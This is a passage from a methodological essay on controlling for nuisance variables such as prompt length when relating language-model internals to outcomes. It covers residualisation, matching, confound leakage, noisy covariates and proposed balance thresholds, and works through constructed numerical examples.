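The shrinkage matters less when the researcher retrains the probe on the residuals. In *Riding Brainwaves in LLM Space*, Subramanian, Bettadapura and Sathish (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of 30 readers to predict that person's EEG and pupil size from a language model's activations on each word. They then regressed word frequency, word length, sentence position and surprisal out of each person's measurements and retrained the probes. If the activations encode these four properties linearly, the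 retrained probe's weights can subtract them out, so leaving the activations unadjusted does little harm.

The word properties explained little of the variance, under 1% in EEG and 4.5% in pupil size, and Subramanian and colleagues find this reassuring. But the probes did not explain much either. For pupil size, the correlation fell from 0.258 before the adjustment to 0.181 after it, or from 6.7% of the variance to 3.3%. The advantage of the personal probes over a single probe for all readers fell by about two-thirds, from 0.189 to 0.063, though it remained statistically significant. The corresponding fall for high-frequency EEG power was smaller, from 0.163 to 0.112.

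### Splitting on the residual

Researchers combine residualisation with grouping mainly because matching fails when the internal measure follows the nuisance variable closely. If the probe score almost always rises with length, few long prompts have low scores and few short ones have high scores, so the matched sample contains mostly medium-length prompts with scores near the median. *Group-matching algorithms for subjects and items* (2021) gives an example from psychology, where matching autistic participants with others on IQ could leave only participants with very high IQ.

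A median split on the residual avoids this. In the constructed example, the residual is 0.8u, and u is independent of length. The high and low groups therefore have the same length distribution, and the spurious gap of 0.48 in the outcome falls to zero. All 1,000 prompts stay in the analysis, whereas exact matching could keep about 590.

However, the groups now reflect whether a prompt's score is high or low for its length, so some prompts in the high group have lower scores than some in the low group. For example, a long prompt with L = 2 and S = 1.0 has a predicted score of 1.2, so its residual is −0.2 and it goes into the low group. A short prompt with L = −2 and S = −1.0 has a residual of 0.2 and goes into the high group.

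The table shows how this depends on the correlation between S and L, assuming normal variables and a median split.

| Correlation of S with L | Most that exact matching can retain | Prompts that change group when S is residualised | Gap in S between the residual groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81% | 10% | 1.52 |
| 0.6 | 59% | 20% | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 29% | 36% | 0.70 |

The gap in S is measured in standard deviations and would be 1.60 without residualisation. At a correlation of 0.9, the residual split keeps every prompt, but the groups differ much less in S, so a real effect is harder to detect. Residualising S cannot supply the long, low-scoring prompts that were missing when matching.

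The residual, or how high a score is for the prompt's length, suits a claim that the internal measure carries information beyond length, but not a claim about the score's level, such as that a model hedges whenever the score exceeds zero. Among prompts with L = 2, about 87% of the low residual group would still have a positive score, so the model would hedge on most prompts in both groups.

A residual can also rank units very differently from the measure it came from. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a distance based on text compression to measure how different two models' outputs are. It then removes the part of that distance predicted by a permuted control, which preserves word frequencies but not word order. Among pairs of models with similar semantic distance, the original measure and its residual had a rank correlation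 of −0.409. Only the residual was associated with less correlated failure (−0.148), so applying this result to compression distance in general would give the wrong sign.

### Removing length from a circuit score

Chen and colleagues studied which maths problems are most useful for training a model by reinforcement learning. Their internal measure is how strongly a problem activates 46 attention heads in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They chose the heads by zeroing each head's output and recording how much the model's loss increased on olympiad-style problems compared with simple arithmetic.

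Chen and colleagues scored each problem by finding the largest output norm that each of the 46 heads reached at any token, then averaging these maxima over the heads. Longer problems give every head more chances to reach a large value, and the raw score had a correlation of 0.568 with token count. They regressed the score on the logarithm of token count and ranked 17,186 problems by the residual, which reduced the correlation with token count to 0.013.

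Least squares makes the residual's correlation with log length exactly zero, so its correlation with the raw count was almost guaranteed to fall to a small value. Chen and colleagues also report a more informative check, the overlap between the highest-scoring tenth of problems and the longest tenth. They use the Jaccard index, which is the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. It fell from 0.286 to 0.057, close to the 0.053 expected by chance. This means about 44% of the highest-scoring problems were among the longest before residualisation, and about 11% were afterwards.

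Using the logarithm of length instead of the raw count or its square root made little difference. Length explained 32.2% of the variance in the score with the raw count, 34.1% with the square root and 34.4% with the logarithm. The lowest-scoring tenths under the three versions had pairwise Jaccard overlaps of 0.740 to 0.891, so any two shared about 85–94% of their problems.

Training on the lowest-scoring tenth beat training on a random tenth by 2.0 points on the benchmark GSM8K, 2.9 on Minerva Math and 1.6 on OlympiadBench, averaged over five training runs. The overlap with the longest problems concerns the highest-scoring tenth, but the length of problems in the lowest-scoring and random tenths would be more relevant to this result. Removing one of the five runs halves the GSM8K gain to 1.0 point. Selecting the top tenth by 46 random heads raised GSM8K by about as much as the main method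 did, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the particular heads the main method uses.

### Length bins and residuals in a pretraining study

Su and colleagues combined grouping within bins with residualisation. They measured how much a question's likelihood varied across eight models of the same design, each trained on web pages from a different year between 2017 and 2024. The measure was the standard deviation of the eight negative log-likelihoods divided by their mean. They calculated it for 16,239 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and compared the accuracy of six other models on the high-variation and low-variation groups.

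The measure falls with text length, so Su and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten length bins, took the top and bottom thirds by the measure within each bin, and pooled them across bins. At the end of training, accuracy was 7.3 points higher in the top group than in the bottom group, on a scale where random guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100. The top group was more accurate in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

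High-variability questions were also slightly easier on average, as measured by their mean negative log-likelihood. Within each length bin of each benchmark, Su and colleagues regressed variability on this mean and its square, then split the questions into thirds by their residuals. The average gap halved to 3.7 points.

| Benchmark | Correlation of variability with mean negative log-likelihood | Gap with length bins only | Gap after residualisation |
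|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | −0.08 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.05 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| MMLU | −0.10 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| WinoGrande | −0.10 | 1.7 | −2.3 |
| HellaSwag | −0.24 | 7.8 | −1.4 |
| PIQA | −0.24 | 16.1 | 5.0 |

HellaSwag and PIQA had the strongest correlations, at −0.24, and lost 9 and 11 points. These correlations are modest, but likelihood is a very strong predictor of accuracy. When the questions were split by mean negative log-likelihood, accuracy was 31.1 points higher on the more likely ones, so an imbalance that looks small can account for most of a result.

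Su and colleagues also residualised on the year-specific models' accuracy and on their margin, which measures how strongly they favoured the right answer over the wrong ones. The gap fell to 1.4 points and was positive in only 22 of 36 settings, close to the 18 expected by chance. They say that these variables may not capture all of the difficulty, and that the 7.3 points should not be read as an independent effect of variability. The 1.4 points could also be an underestimate. If some property of the knowledge makes a question both more variable and easier to learn, the year-specific models' accuracy partly reflects that property, so adjusting for accuracy removes some of the relation under study.

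### Regression after matching

Regression after matching keeps the original meaning of "high" and "low". It also protects against errors in either step, as a formula from Athey and colleagues shows. With one nuisance variable, and apart from random noise, the error in the adjusted gap is

(difference in the nuisance variable after matching) × (error in its estimated slope)

In the constructed example, the groups differ by 0.96 in length and the true slope of Y on length is 0.5. Suppose matching reduces the difference to 0.10 and the researcher estimates the slope as 0.4, an error of 0.1. Matching alone leaves a spurious gap of 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05. Regression alone leaves 0.96 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Using both leaves 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.01.

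This also explains why *Rebar* can residualise only the outcome without much shrinkage. After matching, group membership is nearly uncorrelated with the nuisance variables, so the factor 1 − r² is close to 1. *Rebar* also trains its outcome model on unmatched units, so the model cannot fit chance patterns in the matched ones.

*Inference with weights* (Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour, 2026) recommends regressing the outcome on the group label, the mean-centred nuisance variables, and the product of each with the label. The products allow length to have a different slope in each group. The regression uses the weights from matching and standard errors that allow for unequal variances. If the groups are exactly balanced, the estimated gap equals the plain difference in means. The standard errors can be up to 30% smaller, and shrink most when the nuisance variables predict the outcome well.

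### The wrong variable or the wrong curve

Residualising on a mediator can reverse a result. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that a model trained towards a certain response style made required disclosures about 22 percentage points less often than the original model. Adding log response length to the regression flipped the sign of this difference. The paper interprets this as over-adjustment, because the training also affects response length. It then controlled length directly by instructing the models to write about 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters.

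Even with the right nuisance variable, a regression removes only the form of relationship it models. Suppose the researcher in the constructed example regresses S on raw token count, but S is actually related to the natural logarithm of length, which has a standard deviation of 1. The residual is exactly uncorrelated with token count, but it still correlates at 0.28 with log length and at 0.14 with the outcome, which is almost half the original spurious correlation of 0.30. Adding squared terms or smooth curves to the regression helps, as does checking the residual against several transformations of the nuisance variable.

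Dividing by a nuisance variable is a different adjustment, and it works only if the measure is proportional to that variable. Su and colleagues divide by the mean negative log-likelihood in their measure, but the measure still correlated with that mean. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) divides distances between activations by each language's average activation norm, because the norm has a rank correlation of 0.786 with how well-resourced the language is. The average distance was 67% larger for high-resource languages than for low-resource ones before the division, and 40% larger after it. It is hard to tell whether the division removed too much or too little without also checking how the ratio varies with the norm.

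Residuals can also have the same mean at every length but a different spread. Suppose half the prompts are short, with residuals that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are long, with a standard deviation of 2. A median split puts equal numbers of long prompts in each group, but about 86% of the prompts in both the top tenth and the bottom tenth are long. These tenths are balanced against each other, but either is badly unbalanced against a random tenth, which is the comparison Chen and colleagues make. Ranking the residuals within each length bin, as Su and colleagues do, prevents this imbalance.

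*Do speech foundation models really learn words?* (2026) had a similar difficulty. The study removed phoneme identity from the activations of two speech models to see whether probes could still recognise words. It also trained a linear probe to identify phonemes from the residuals, which should have been impossible. This check showed that the residuals also had to be standardised, presumably because their distributions had different shapes for different phonemes. With standardised residuals, the probes still recognised words of three to six phonemes well above the baselines.

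The final groups need their own balance check, because steps after residualisation can bring an imbalance back. The compression study used a separate regression for each prompt and notes that averaging the residuals over prompts can make them correlate with the control again.

### Sparse features and flexible classifiers

Residualisation can add nuisance information to a variable that had little before. For example, a hypothetical SAE feature fires on 5% of prompts, slightly more often on long ones, and has an activation of exactly zero on the rest. Regressing its activation on length gives a small positive slope, so the residual for each zero-activation prompt is minus the predicted activation, which falls steadily as length increases.

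If the researcher splits this residual at the median, the high group contains the prompts on which the feature fires plus the shorter of the remaining prompts, and the low group contains the longer ones. The residual has zero correlation with length across all prompts, but if length is normally distributed, the mean lengths of the two groups differ by about 1.5 standard deviations. For a feature like this, it is better to compare prompts where it fires with length-matched prompts where it does not.

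The same mechanism affects classifiers. A linear probe can recover little about length from such a residual, but a decision tree can separate out the prompts on which the feature fires and then predict the length of the others. Hamdan and colleagues (2023) call this problem confound leakage, and show in *Confound-leakage* that linear confound removal followed by a nonlinear classifier can raise accuracy instead of lowering it. A rise in accuracy after residualisation is therefore a warning sign of leakage, which the researcher can test for by training the same kind of classifier to predict the nuisance variable from the residuals.

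### Regressions fitted on the test data

A regression on many nuisance variables also removes noise. If a measurement is pure noise, k nuisance variables explain on average about k/n of its variance across n prompts. This is 0.1% for one variable and 1,000 prompts, but 50% for 50 source indicators and 100 prompts. The residuals then look better balanced than residuals for new prompts would.

When a study also trains a probe, fitting the nuisance regression on all the data can push the probe's held-out accuracy below chance. Suppose the nuisance variable nearly coincides with the class label, as source dataset did in the study by Sahoo and colleagues. Residualisation then makes the two class means equal over the whole dataset. If class A's mean is 0.05 higher than class B's in the four-fifths of the data used for training, it must be 0.20 lower in the held-out fifth. A probe that learns that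 A is higher is then wrong more often than right on the held-out prompts, with an accuracy of about 46% if the residuals have a standard deviation of 1.

Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2019) report below-chance results of this kind from brain imaging in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*. As a remedy, they recommend fitting the nuisance regression on the training data only and applying its coefficients to the held-out data. Below-chance accuracy after residualisation is thus a sign of a faulty procedure, not strong evidence that the activations lack the information being decoded.

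Researchers who need a residual for every unit can use cross-fitting. They divide the prompts into, say, five parts, fit the regression on four, calculate residuals for the fifth, and repeat until every part has residuals. All tokens from one prompt should go into the same part. Intervals should also reflect the uncertainty in the nuisance regression. Lu accounted for this by refitting the regression in every bootstrap sample.

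*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses a probe to predict whether a model's code will pass its tests from the activations before the model starts writing. The probe's layer and settings were chosen using only the training part of each split. Linearly removing prompt length from every dimension of the activation vectors lowered the AUC from 0.881 to 0.842. Some nonlinear effect of length may remain, but it is unlikely to explain the result, because length alone gave an AUC of only 0.657 and more flexible models of length did no better.

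Significance tests on residuals also need care. A permutation test shuffles one variable many times to find how large a correlation chance alone would produce, assuming that the shuffled values are interchangeable. Residuals are not quite interchangeable because they all depend on the same estimated coefficients, as *Hypothesis testing at the extremes* points out. *Permutation Inference for Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2020) simulated canonical correlation analysis, which looks for related combinations of two sets of variables, and found that removing the same nuisance variables from both sets greatly inflated the false positive rate. Transforming the residuals before shuffling, with either the Huh-Jhun or the Theil method, brought the rate back to the intended level. The problem is negligible with one nuisance variable and 1,000 prompts.

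### Noisy nuisance variables

Residualising on a noisy measure of a nuisance variable removes only part of that variable's influence, for the same reason that matching on one does. Suppose that L in the constructed example is true difficulty instead of length, and that the researcher has only an estimate, L*, with a reliability of 0.7. True difficulty then accounts for 70% of the variance in L*, and the rest is random error.

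The noise multiplies each correlation with difficulty by √0.7, or 0.837. The correlation of S with L* is therefore 0.6 × 0.837 = 0.502, and that of Y with L* is 0.5 × 0.837 = 0.418. The correlation between S and Y is still 0.30. The partial correlation, which is the correlation between the two residuals, is

(0.30 − 0.502 × 0.418) / √((1 − 0.502²)(1 − 0.418²)) = 0.09 / 0.786 = 0.11

The correct partial correlation is zero, because S has no relation to Y at a fixed true difficulty. The residuals are nevertheless exactly uncorrelated with L*, so a balance check on the estimate does not reveal the error. The partial correlation would be 0.04 with a reliability of 0.9, and 0.18 with a reliability of 0.5.

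More data makes the false result more convincing. A partial correlation of 0.11 is statistically significant at the 5% level roughly half the time with about 300 prompts, and about 95% of the time with 1,000. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) make this argument in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* and warn that many claims that one variable predicts an outcome "over and above" another may be false positives of this kind.

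If the researcher knows the reliability, a correction is possible. Random error in L* does not change its covariance with S or Y, but it inflates the variance of L*. Multiplying that variance by the reliability before calculating the partial correlation removes the error, and in the example it brings the result back to zero. When the reliability is unknown, the researcher can calculate the value at which the partial correlation would vanish:

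critical reliability = (correlation of S with L*) × (correlation of Y with L*) / (correlation of S with Y)

Here the critical reliability is 0.502 × 0.418 / 0.30 = 0.70. If the estimate of difficulty could plausibly be that unreliable, noise in it is enough to explain the whole association. If the critical reliability were 0.2, and two independent estimates of difficulty correlated at 0.8, noise would be an unlikely explanation.

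## Setting the threshold that a claim must meet

Researchers usually take the thresholds for a balance gate from medicine and statistics. The two most common limits on the standardised difference are 0.10 and 0.25, and the second often comes with a rule that variance ratios should lie between 0.5 and 2. These limits are now used for purposes they were not intended for.

### Where 0.10 and 0.25 come from

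Austin attributes the 0.10 limit to *Validating recommendations for coronary angiography* (Normand, Landrum and colleagues, 2001), a study of whether following medical guidance on examining the heart's arteries improved survival after a heart attack. The study used a matched sample of 19,568 patients. If they were split evenly between two groups, chance alone would give standardised differences with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A difference of 0.10 would then be seven standard deviations from zero and would almost certainly mean that the groups differ systematically. With 100 prompts per group, chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

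Austin endorses the limit only weakly. He writes that there is no clear consensus on a limit, that the acceptable imbalance probably depends on how well the variable predicts the outcome, and that both 0.10 and 0.25 are arbitrary.

The 0.25 limit has a less certain origin. SAS's *The PSMATCH Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, recommends standardised differences of at most 0.25 and variance ratios between 0.5 and 2, citing Stuart's review and a page of *Using Propensity Scores to Help Design Observational Studies* (Rubin, 2001). But on that page Rubin asks for the groups' mean propensity scores to be less than half a standard deviation apart, unless the variables are nearly symmetric with similar variances and the groups are about equal in size. He also asks for variance ratios close to 1, and gives 1/2 and 2, the manual's limits, as examples of ratios that are "far too extreme".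 *Does capitation affect patient satisfaction and prevalence of out-of-pocket payments*, a health insurance study from Ghana, credits Rubin with a range of 0.8 to 1.25 for variance ratios, which is closer to his text.

The manual's limit of 0.25 standard deviations applies to each nuisance variable, whereas Rubin's limit of 0.5 applies to the propensity score, which combines them all. If the groups differ by 0.25 on each of four uncorrelated normal variables, they differ by √4 × 0.25 = 0.5 on the linear combination that best separates them. With five or more such variables, groups can meet the manual's limit on every variable and still exceed Rubin's.

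Rubin's conditions determine whether regression can reliably correct for differences between groups. He illustrates them with calculations that he and Cochran published in 1973, in which the outcome is a curved function of one nuisance variable and the researcher adjusts with a straight line. When the means are 0.25 standard deviations apart and the variances are equal, the adjustment removes almost exactly 100% of the bias. With the same means and a variance ratio of 2, it removes only 48% of the bias for one curve and makes the bias about four times as large for another. Regression may therefore fail to correct the bias in a study that only just meets both of the manual's limits.

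The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, applies two cut-offs to studies without sound randomisation. If the groups differ by at most 0.05 standard deviations on a baseline measure, usually earlier test scores, the study needs no statistical adjustment. Between 0.05 and 0.25, it must adjust for the measure, and above 0.25 it doesn't meet the standard. The strict lower limit makes sense for test scores because they predict later scores well. If the two correlate at 0.8, then without adjustment a difference of 0.05 produces a bias of 0.04 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.25 produces 0.20.

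None of the interpretability studies discussed so far validated a threshold on model internals, so a researcher who adopts 0.10 or 0.25 is assuming that thresholds from studies of patients and pupils also suit model internals. A validation study would be fairly easy to run. The researcher would keep the real prompts, nuisance variables and internal measure, but generate an artificial outcome from the nuisance variables alone. The true effect of the internal measure would then be zero, so any difference in outcome between the matched groups would measure the bias remaining at each level of imbalance.

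### From an imbalance to a bias

If the outcome changes in a straight line with a nuisance variable, then

leftover bias = standardised difference × change in the outcome per standard deviation of the nuisance variable

In the constructed example of 1,000 prompts, each standard deviation of log length adds 0.5 to the outcome. An imbalance of 0.10 leaves a spurious gap of about 0.05 standard deviations, and an imbalance of 0.25 leaves about 0.12. Both figures are slightly too high because the standard deviation of length within the groups is 0.88, not 1. A bias of 0.12 hardly matters for a reported gap of 1.0, but it could account for all of a reported gap of 0.10.

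Two earlier examples show how much the second factor varies. In the study by Su and colleagues, accuracy differed by 31.1 points between more and less likely questions. If likelihood is normally distributed and the study compared the outer thirds, accuracy differs by about 14 points per standard deviation of likelihood. An imbalance of 0.25 standard deviations would then produce a gap of 3.6 points. After Su and colleagues residualised on likelihood, a gap of 3.7 points remained, so groups that passed a 0.25 limit could have shown a gap of about that size even if there were no real relation.

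Firing frequency mattered much less in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*. If removing the remaining imbalance of 0.165 changed the accuracy gap at the same rate as loose matching did, that imbalance was masking only about 0.12 points of a gap of 2.00. The imbalance would still have failed a limit of 0.10.

The formula also gives a limit for each variable, which is the largest tolerable bias divided by the variable's effect on the outcome. If the researcher can tolerate a bias of 0.05, a variable with an effect of 0.5 has a limit of 0.10, and one with an effect of 0.2 has a limit of 0.25.

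When there are several nuisance variables, their biases add, and some may cancel. The effects in the constructed figures below come from one regression that includes all four variables, so correlated variables are not counted twice.

| Nuisance variable | Standardised difference | Effect on the outcome per standard deviation | Leftover bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log length | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
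| Mean word frequency | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Log-probability of the prompt | −0.06 | 0.10 | −0.006 |
| Activation norm | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| Total | | | 0.067 |

A rule that every variable's standardised difference must be below 0.10 rejects these groups because of activation norm, which contributes almost nothing to the bias. If the researcher drops activation norm from the list, the groups pass, but the total bias is still 0.063.

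### Balance on the predicted outcome

A prognostic score does this addition automatically. The score, described in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, is the outcome that a model predicts from a unit's nuisance variables. The researcher fits the model, predicts the outcome for every unit, and compares the mean predictions for the high and low groups. For the four variables in the table, the difference between those means is 0.067, the same as the total.

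Stuart, Lee and Leacy (2013), in *Prognostic score-based balance measures can be a useful diagnostic*, compared several balance measures for medical studies that use propensity scores. Balance on the prognostic score correlated most strongly with the actual bias, and it generally performed well even when the prognostic score model was wrong.

The difference in prognostic scores is most useful in the units of the outcome. If the researcher divides it by the standard deviation of the scores, as for an ordinary standardised difference, it no longer shows how large the bias is. A standardised difference of 0.10 in the score means a bias of 0.05 standard deviations of the outcome if the score correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, but only 0.01 if the correlation is 0.1.

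Fitting a prognostic score requires outcome data, which creates two difficulties. The first is the same shrinkage that comes from residualising only the outcome. Medical researchers avoid it by fitting the model to untreated patients. A comparison of high and low groups has no untreated units, so the researcher should include the internal measure in the regression and then leave its term out of the predictions. The second is that the researcher might see the study's result while choosing how to match. To prevent this, the researcher can set aside some of the prompts, say a fifth, to fit the model and exclude them from the comparison.

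Other measures don't use the outcome. *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* describes a simulation by Franklin and colleagues in which two balance measures were consistently and strongly associated with bias. One was a weighted sum of the absolute differences in the variables, their squares and their pairwise products. The other was the AUC of a model retrained on the matched sample to predict which group each unit belongs to. For a single normal variable, standardised differences of 0.10 and 0.25 correspond to AUCs of about 0.53 and 0.57, compared with 0.5 for identical groups.

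This AUC must come from the matched sample, because the AUC of the original propensity model, before matching, is a poor guide to balance. In Austin's simulation, leaving an important product of two variables out of the model led to much worse balance but lowered the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.81. The AUC should also come from units that the classifier did not train on, because a flexible classifier can memorise group labels.

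### How often chance fails a study

Suppose a researcher ignores the internal measure and assigns prompts to two groups at random. The standardised difference on any nuisance variable then has a standard deviation of √(2/n), where n is the number of prompts per group. With 500 per group this is 0.063, so 0.10 is 1.58 standard deviations from zero, and a difference larger than 0.10 in either direction occurs 11% of the time. With ten independent nuisance variables, the probability that at least one difference exceeds 0.10 is 1 − 0.886¹⁰, or 70%.

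| Prompts per group | One variable exceeds 0.10 | At least one of ten exceeds 0.10 | At least one of ten exceeds 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | over 99% | 55% |
| 500 | 11% | 70% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |

Correlations among the nuisance variables make these joint failures less common. For tokens from shared prompts, n is the effective number of units.

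Randomly assigned groups need about 1,570 prompts each to have a 95% chance of passing a limit of 0.10 on all ten variables. Many medical database studies are much larger. *Electronic health record phenotype choice and real-world outcome estimates* formed between 555,617 and 678,739 matched pairs in each of three comparisons, and all 13 of its variables met a prespecified limit of 0.10. In samples of that size, it is practically impossible for a variable to exceed the limit by chance alone.

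Matching makes the variables it uses less likely to fail the threshold by chance, because matched partners resemble each other. Austin measured the remaining chance variation by randomly swapping the treated and untreated labels within each of his 2,430 pairs and recalculating the standardised difference, 1,000 times. For two independent groups of that size, 95% of values would fall within ±0.056. In the matched pairs, the 95% range was ±0.033 for age and about ±0.006 for a history of high blood lipids, the variable on which the groups had differed most before matching.

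Austin recommends improving the propensity model until the standardised differences fall within this chance range. Imai, King and Stuart argue instead that researchers should reduce imbalance without limit. Austin objects that even the true propensity score would leave some imbalance, and that matching on every variable is often impossible. His rule is useful for judging whether a propensity model is adequate, but it is awkward as a threshold for claims because it permits more imbalance as the sample shrinks. With 100 independent prompts per group, it would allow a difference of 0.28, which leaves a bias of about 0.14 in the constructed example. Austin's remedy for small samples is to adjust for the remaining differences by regression.

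A threshold can apply to either the largest imbalance or the average. The largest depends heavily on how many variables the researcher checks. With 500 randomly assigned prompts per group and ten variables, the largest absolute difference is typically about 0.12, while the average is about 0.05. But the average can be small even when one variable is badly imbalanced. If nine variables differ by 0.02 and length differs by 0.60, the average is 0.08, and length alone would produce a spurious gap of about 0.30 in the constructed example. *Assessing Balance* reports that both the average and the maximum often correlate highly with bias, so those correlations don't settle which to use. A reasonable compromise is to limit the largest imbalance among the few variables that substantially affect the outcome, and to use the prognostic score for the total imbalance.

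The threshold could instead be an equivalence test, but this requires a large sample. Even if the true difference is zero, a study needs about 1,700 prompts per group for an 80% chance of establishing that a single standardised difference is below 0.10, or about 270 per group for a limit of 0.25. The test is worth requiring only for claims about balance beyond the sample.

### A simulation where good balance did not mean low bias

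All of these thresholds assume that the researcher has measured the nuisance variables in the form that matters. Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) simulated a failure of this assumption in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Four independent, normally distributed variables influenced both the treatment and the outcome, but the methods under test received only nonlinear transformations of them. The true effect of the treatment was 0.71 standard deviations.

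Each method estimated propensity scores for datasets of 1,200 units. Weckstein and colleagues then weighted the units by the inverse probability of the treatment they had received, and averaged the absolute standardised differences over the four variables, once for the hidden originals and once for the transformed versions that an analyst would see. Methods that balanced the hidden variables better had less bias, but balance on the transformed variables was a weak proxy for bias. Weighting by scores from ordinary logistic regression appeared to balance the transformed variables well, but it left the hidden variables unbalanced and the estimated effect badly biased.

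The main analysis in the same preprint, which models the outcome as well as the treatment, shows the size of such errors more clearly. With 1,200 units, estimates from ordinary regression differed from the true effect by about 30%, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in only 5% of the simulated datasets.

Something similar could easily happen with question difficulty. Suppose a researcher measures difficulty by the share of other models that answer a question correctly. Questions that every model answers correctly all score 100%, even if some are much harder than others, so the high and low groups could match on this share and still differ in difficulty.

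The balance check in the simulation used only the means of the transformed variables. Checking squares, products and variance ratios as well might have revealed more of the problem, and these checks are easy to add. But no check on the recorded variables can guarantee balance on what they imperfectly measure, so even a very strict threshold does not remove this source of bias.

When researchers use an AUC to measure balance, calculating it on the model's training data can greatly overstate the imbalance. In samples of 200 units, Weckstein and colleagues found that one flexible model predicted the treatment with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 on its training data, but only 0.70 to 0.72 on held-out data.

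### Rematching until the groups pass

If the matched groups are not balanced enough, the researcher can change the caliper, the distance or the bins and match again. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* compares this to redoing a randomisation that happened to give poor balance, and Rubin agrees that repeated attempts do not bias the result if they use no outcome data.

This protection disappears once the researcher sees the outcomes. In a constructed case, the internal measure has no effect, and the researcher produces 20 matched samples that all meet the balance threshold. Because the samples contain different prompts, their outcome gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the gaps are independent, the largest of the 20 is about 0.075 on average, so a researcher who picks the sample with the largest gap reports an effect of about that size where none exists. Real matched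 samples share many units, which reduces the spread without removing it, as Lu's two ways of binning token count showed.

In interpretability work, it is easy to see the outcomes too early, because they are usually stored in the same file as the activations and the researcher may already have plotted one against the other. The safest approach is to remove the outcome column, or leave the answers ungraded, until the matching is final. Dropping a nuisance variable after seeing that it prevents an interesting result is the same mistake as choosing a matching because it gives a favourable result. A researcher who has already seen the outcomes can start again with new prompts whose outcomes are still unseen.

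Even when researchers repeat the matching without looking at outcomes, they select the sample that scores best on the statistics the threshold applies to, so those statistics will look better than others that nobody checked. This effect is limited, and researchers can get a fairer picture by leaving one or two measures of balance out of the search, such as balance on the squares of the variables, and calculating them only at the end.

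If more than one matched sample meets the threshold, a sensible rule is to choose the largest. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, calipers of 0.10 and 0.05 both met a balance limit of 0.10 on firing frequency, so a researcher following this rule would use the 0.10 caliper, which kept more features.

### A gate written out

The threshold below is a proposal for a study that compares high and low groups. Its numbers are judgements informed by the sources above, and nobody has validated them on model internals. The researcher records the following choices before looking at any outcomes in the main sample.

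The nuisance variables come from the causal diagram, excluding mediators and colliders. A variable is "major" if a change of one standard deviation in it changes the outcome by at least 0.2 standard deviations, as estimated from the held-out prompts or earlier studies. Variables with no available estimate also count as major. The rest are "minor".

The denominator of every standardised difference is the pooled standard deviation of the high and low groups before matching, and token counts are log-transformed.

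The researcher also states the smallest outcome gap worth claiming and expresses the leftover bias from the prognostic score as a proportion of that gap. If the gap is 0.20 standard deviations, a leftover bias of 0.05 is 25% of it.

| Check | Pass | Marginal | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover bias, as a share of the smallest gap worth claiming | up to 25% | 25–50% | over 50% |
| Standardised difference, major variables | up to 0.10 | 0.10–0.25 | over 0.25 |
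| Standardised difference, minor variables | up to 0.25 | 0.25–0.50 | over 0.50 |
| Variance ratio, major continuous variables | 0.80–1.25 | 0.67–0.80 or 1.25–1.50 | below 0.67 or above 1.50 |
| Share of the smaller group retained | at least 50% | 25–50% | under 25% |

A study's verdict is its worst result in any row. The marginal band for variance ratios ends well before 2 because a marginal study relies on regression, and Rubin's figures show that regression is unreliable at a ratio of 2. If the smallest gap worth claiming were 0.20, the constructed groups in the earlier table would be marginal because their total bias of 0.067 is 34% of that gap. Their imbalance of 0.20 in activation norm would pass.

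If the study passes and the usual confidence interval excludes zero, the researcher may claim that the outcome differs between the high and low groups by the observed amount, and that the listed variables, as measured, are too well balanced to explain the difference.

If the study is marginal on balance, the claim must be based on the gap that remains after regression adjustment for all the listed variables. This rule follows the middle band of the What Works Clearinghouse. The claim should state the adjustment, for example "after adjustment for length and word frequency, accuracy was 4 points higher". If the study is marginal on retention, the claim covers only the matched units, and the researcher must describe how they differ from the full set.

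If the study does not meet the threshold, the researcher cannot claim that the internal measure is related to the outcome beyond the nuisance variables. Rubin advises that when the groups differ too much for reliable estimates, it may be wisest to abandon the study and look for better data. Interpretability researchers can often follow this advice by writing or collecting new prompts in which the internal measure and the nuisance variable vary separately.

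Four designs for the constructed 1,000 prompts show how the gate behaves, with 0.20 as the smallest gap worth claiming:

| Design | Standardised difference in length | Leftover bias | Retention | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median split, no matching | 1.09 | 0.48 | 100% | Fail |
| Comparison within two length groups | 0.41 | 0.18 | 100% | Fail |
| Comparison within five length groups | 0.14 | 0.06 | 100% | Marginal |
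| Exact matching on length | 0 | 0 | 59% | Pass |

The exactly matched groups pass the gate, and their outcome gap is close to zero because the internal measure has no effect in this example. Passing the gate makes a claim permissible but is not evidence of an effect.

### A hard gate or a graded report?

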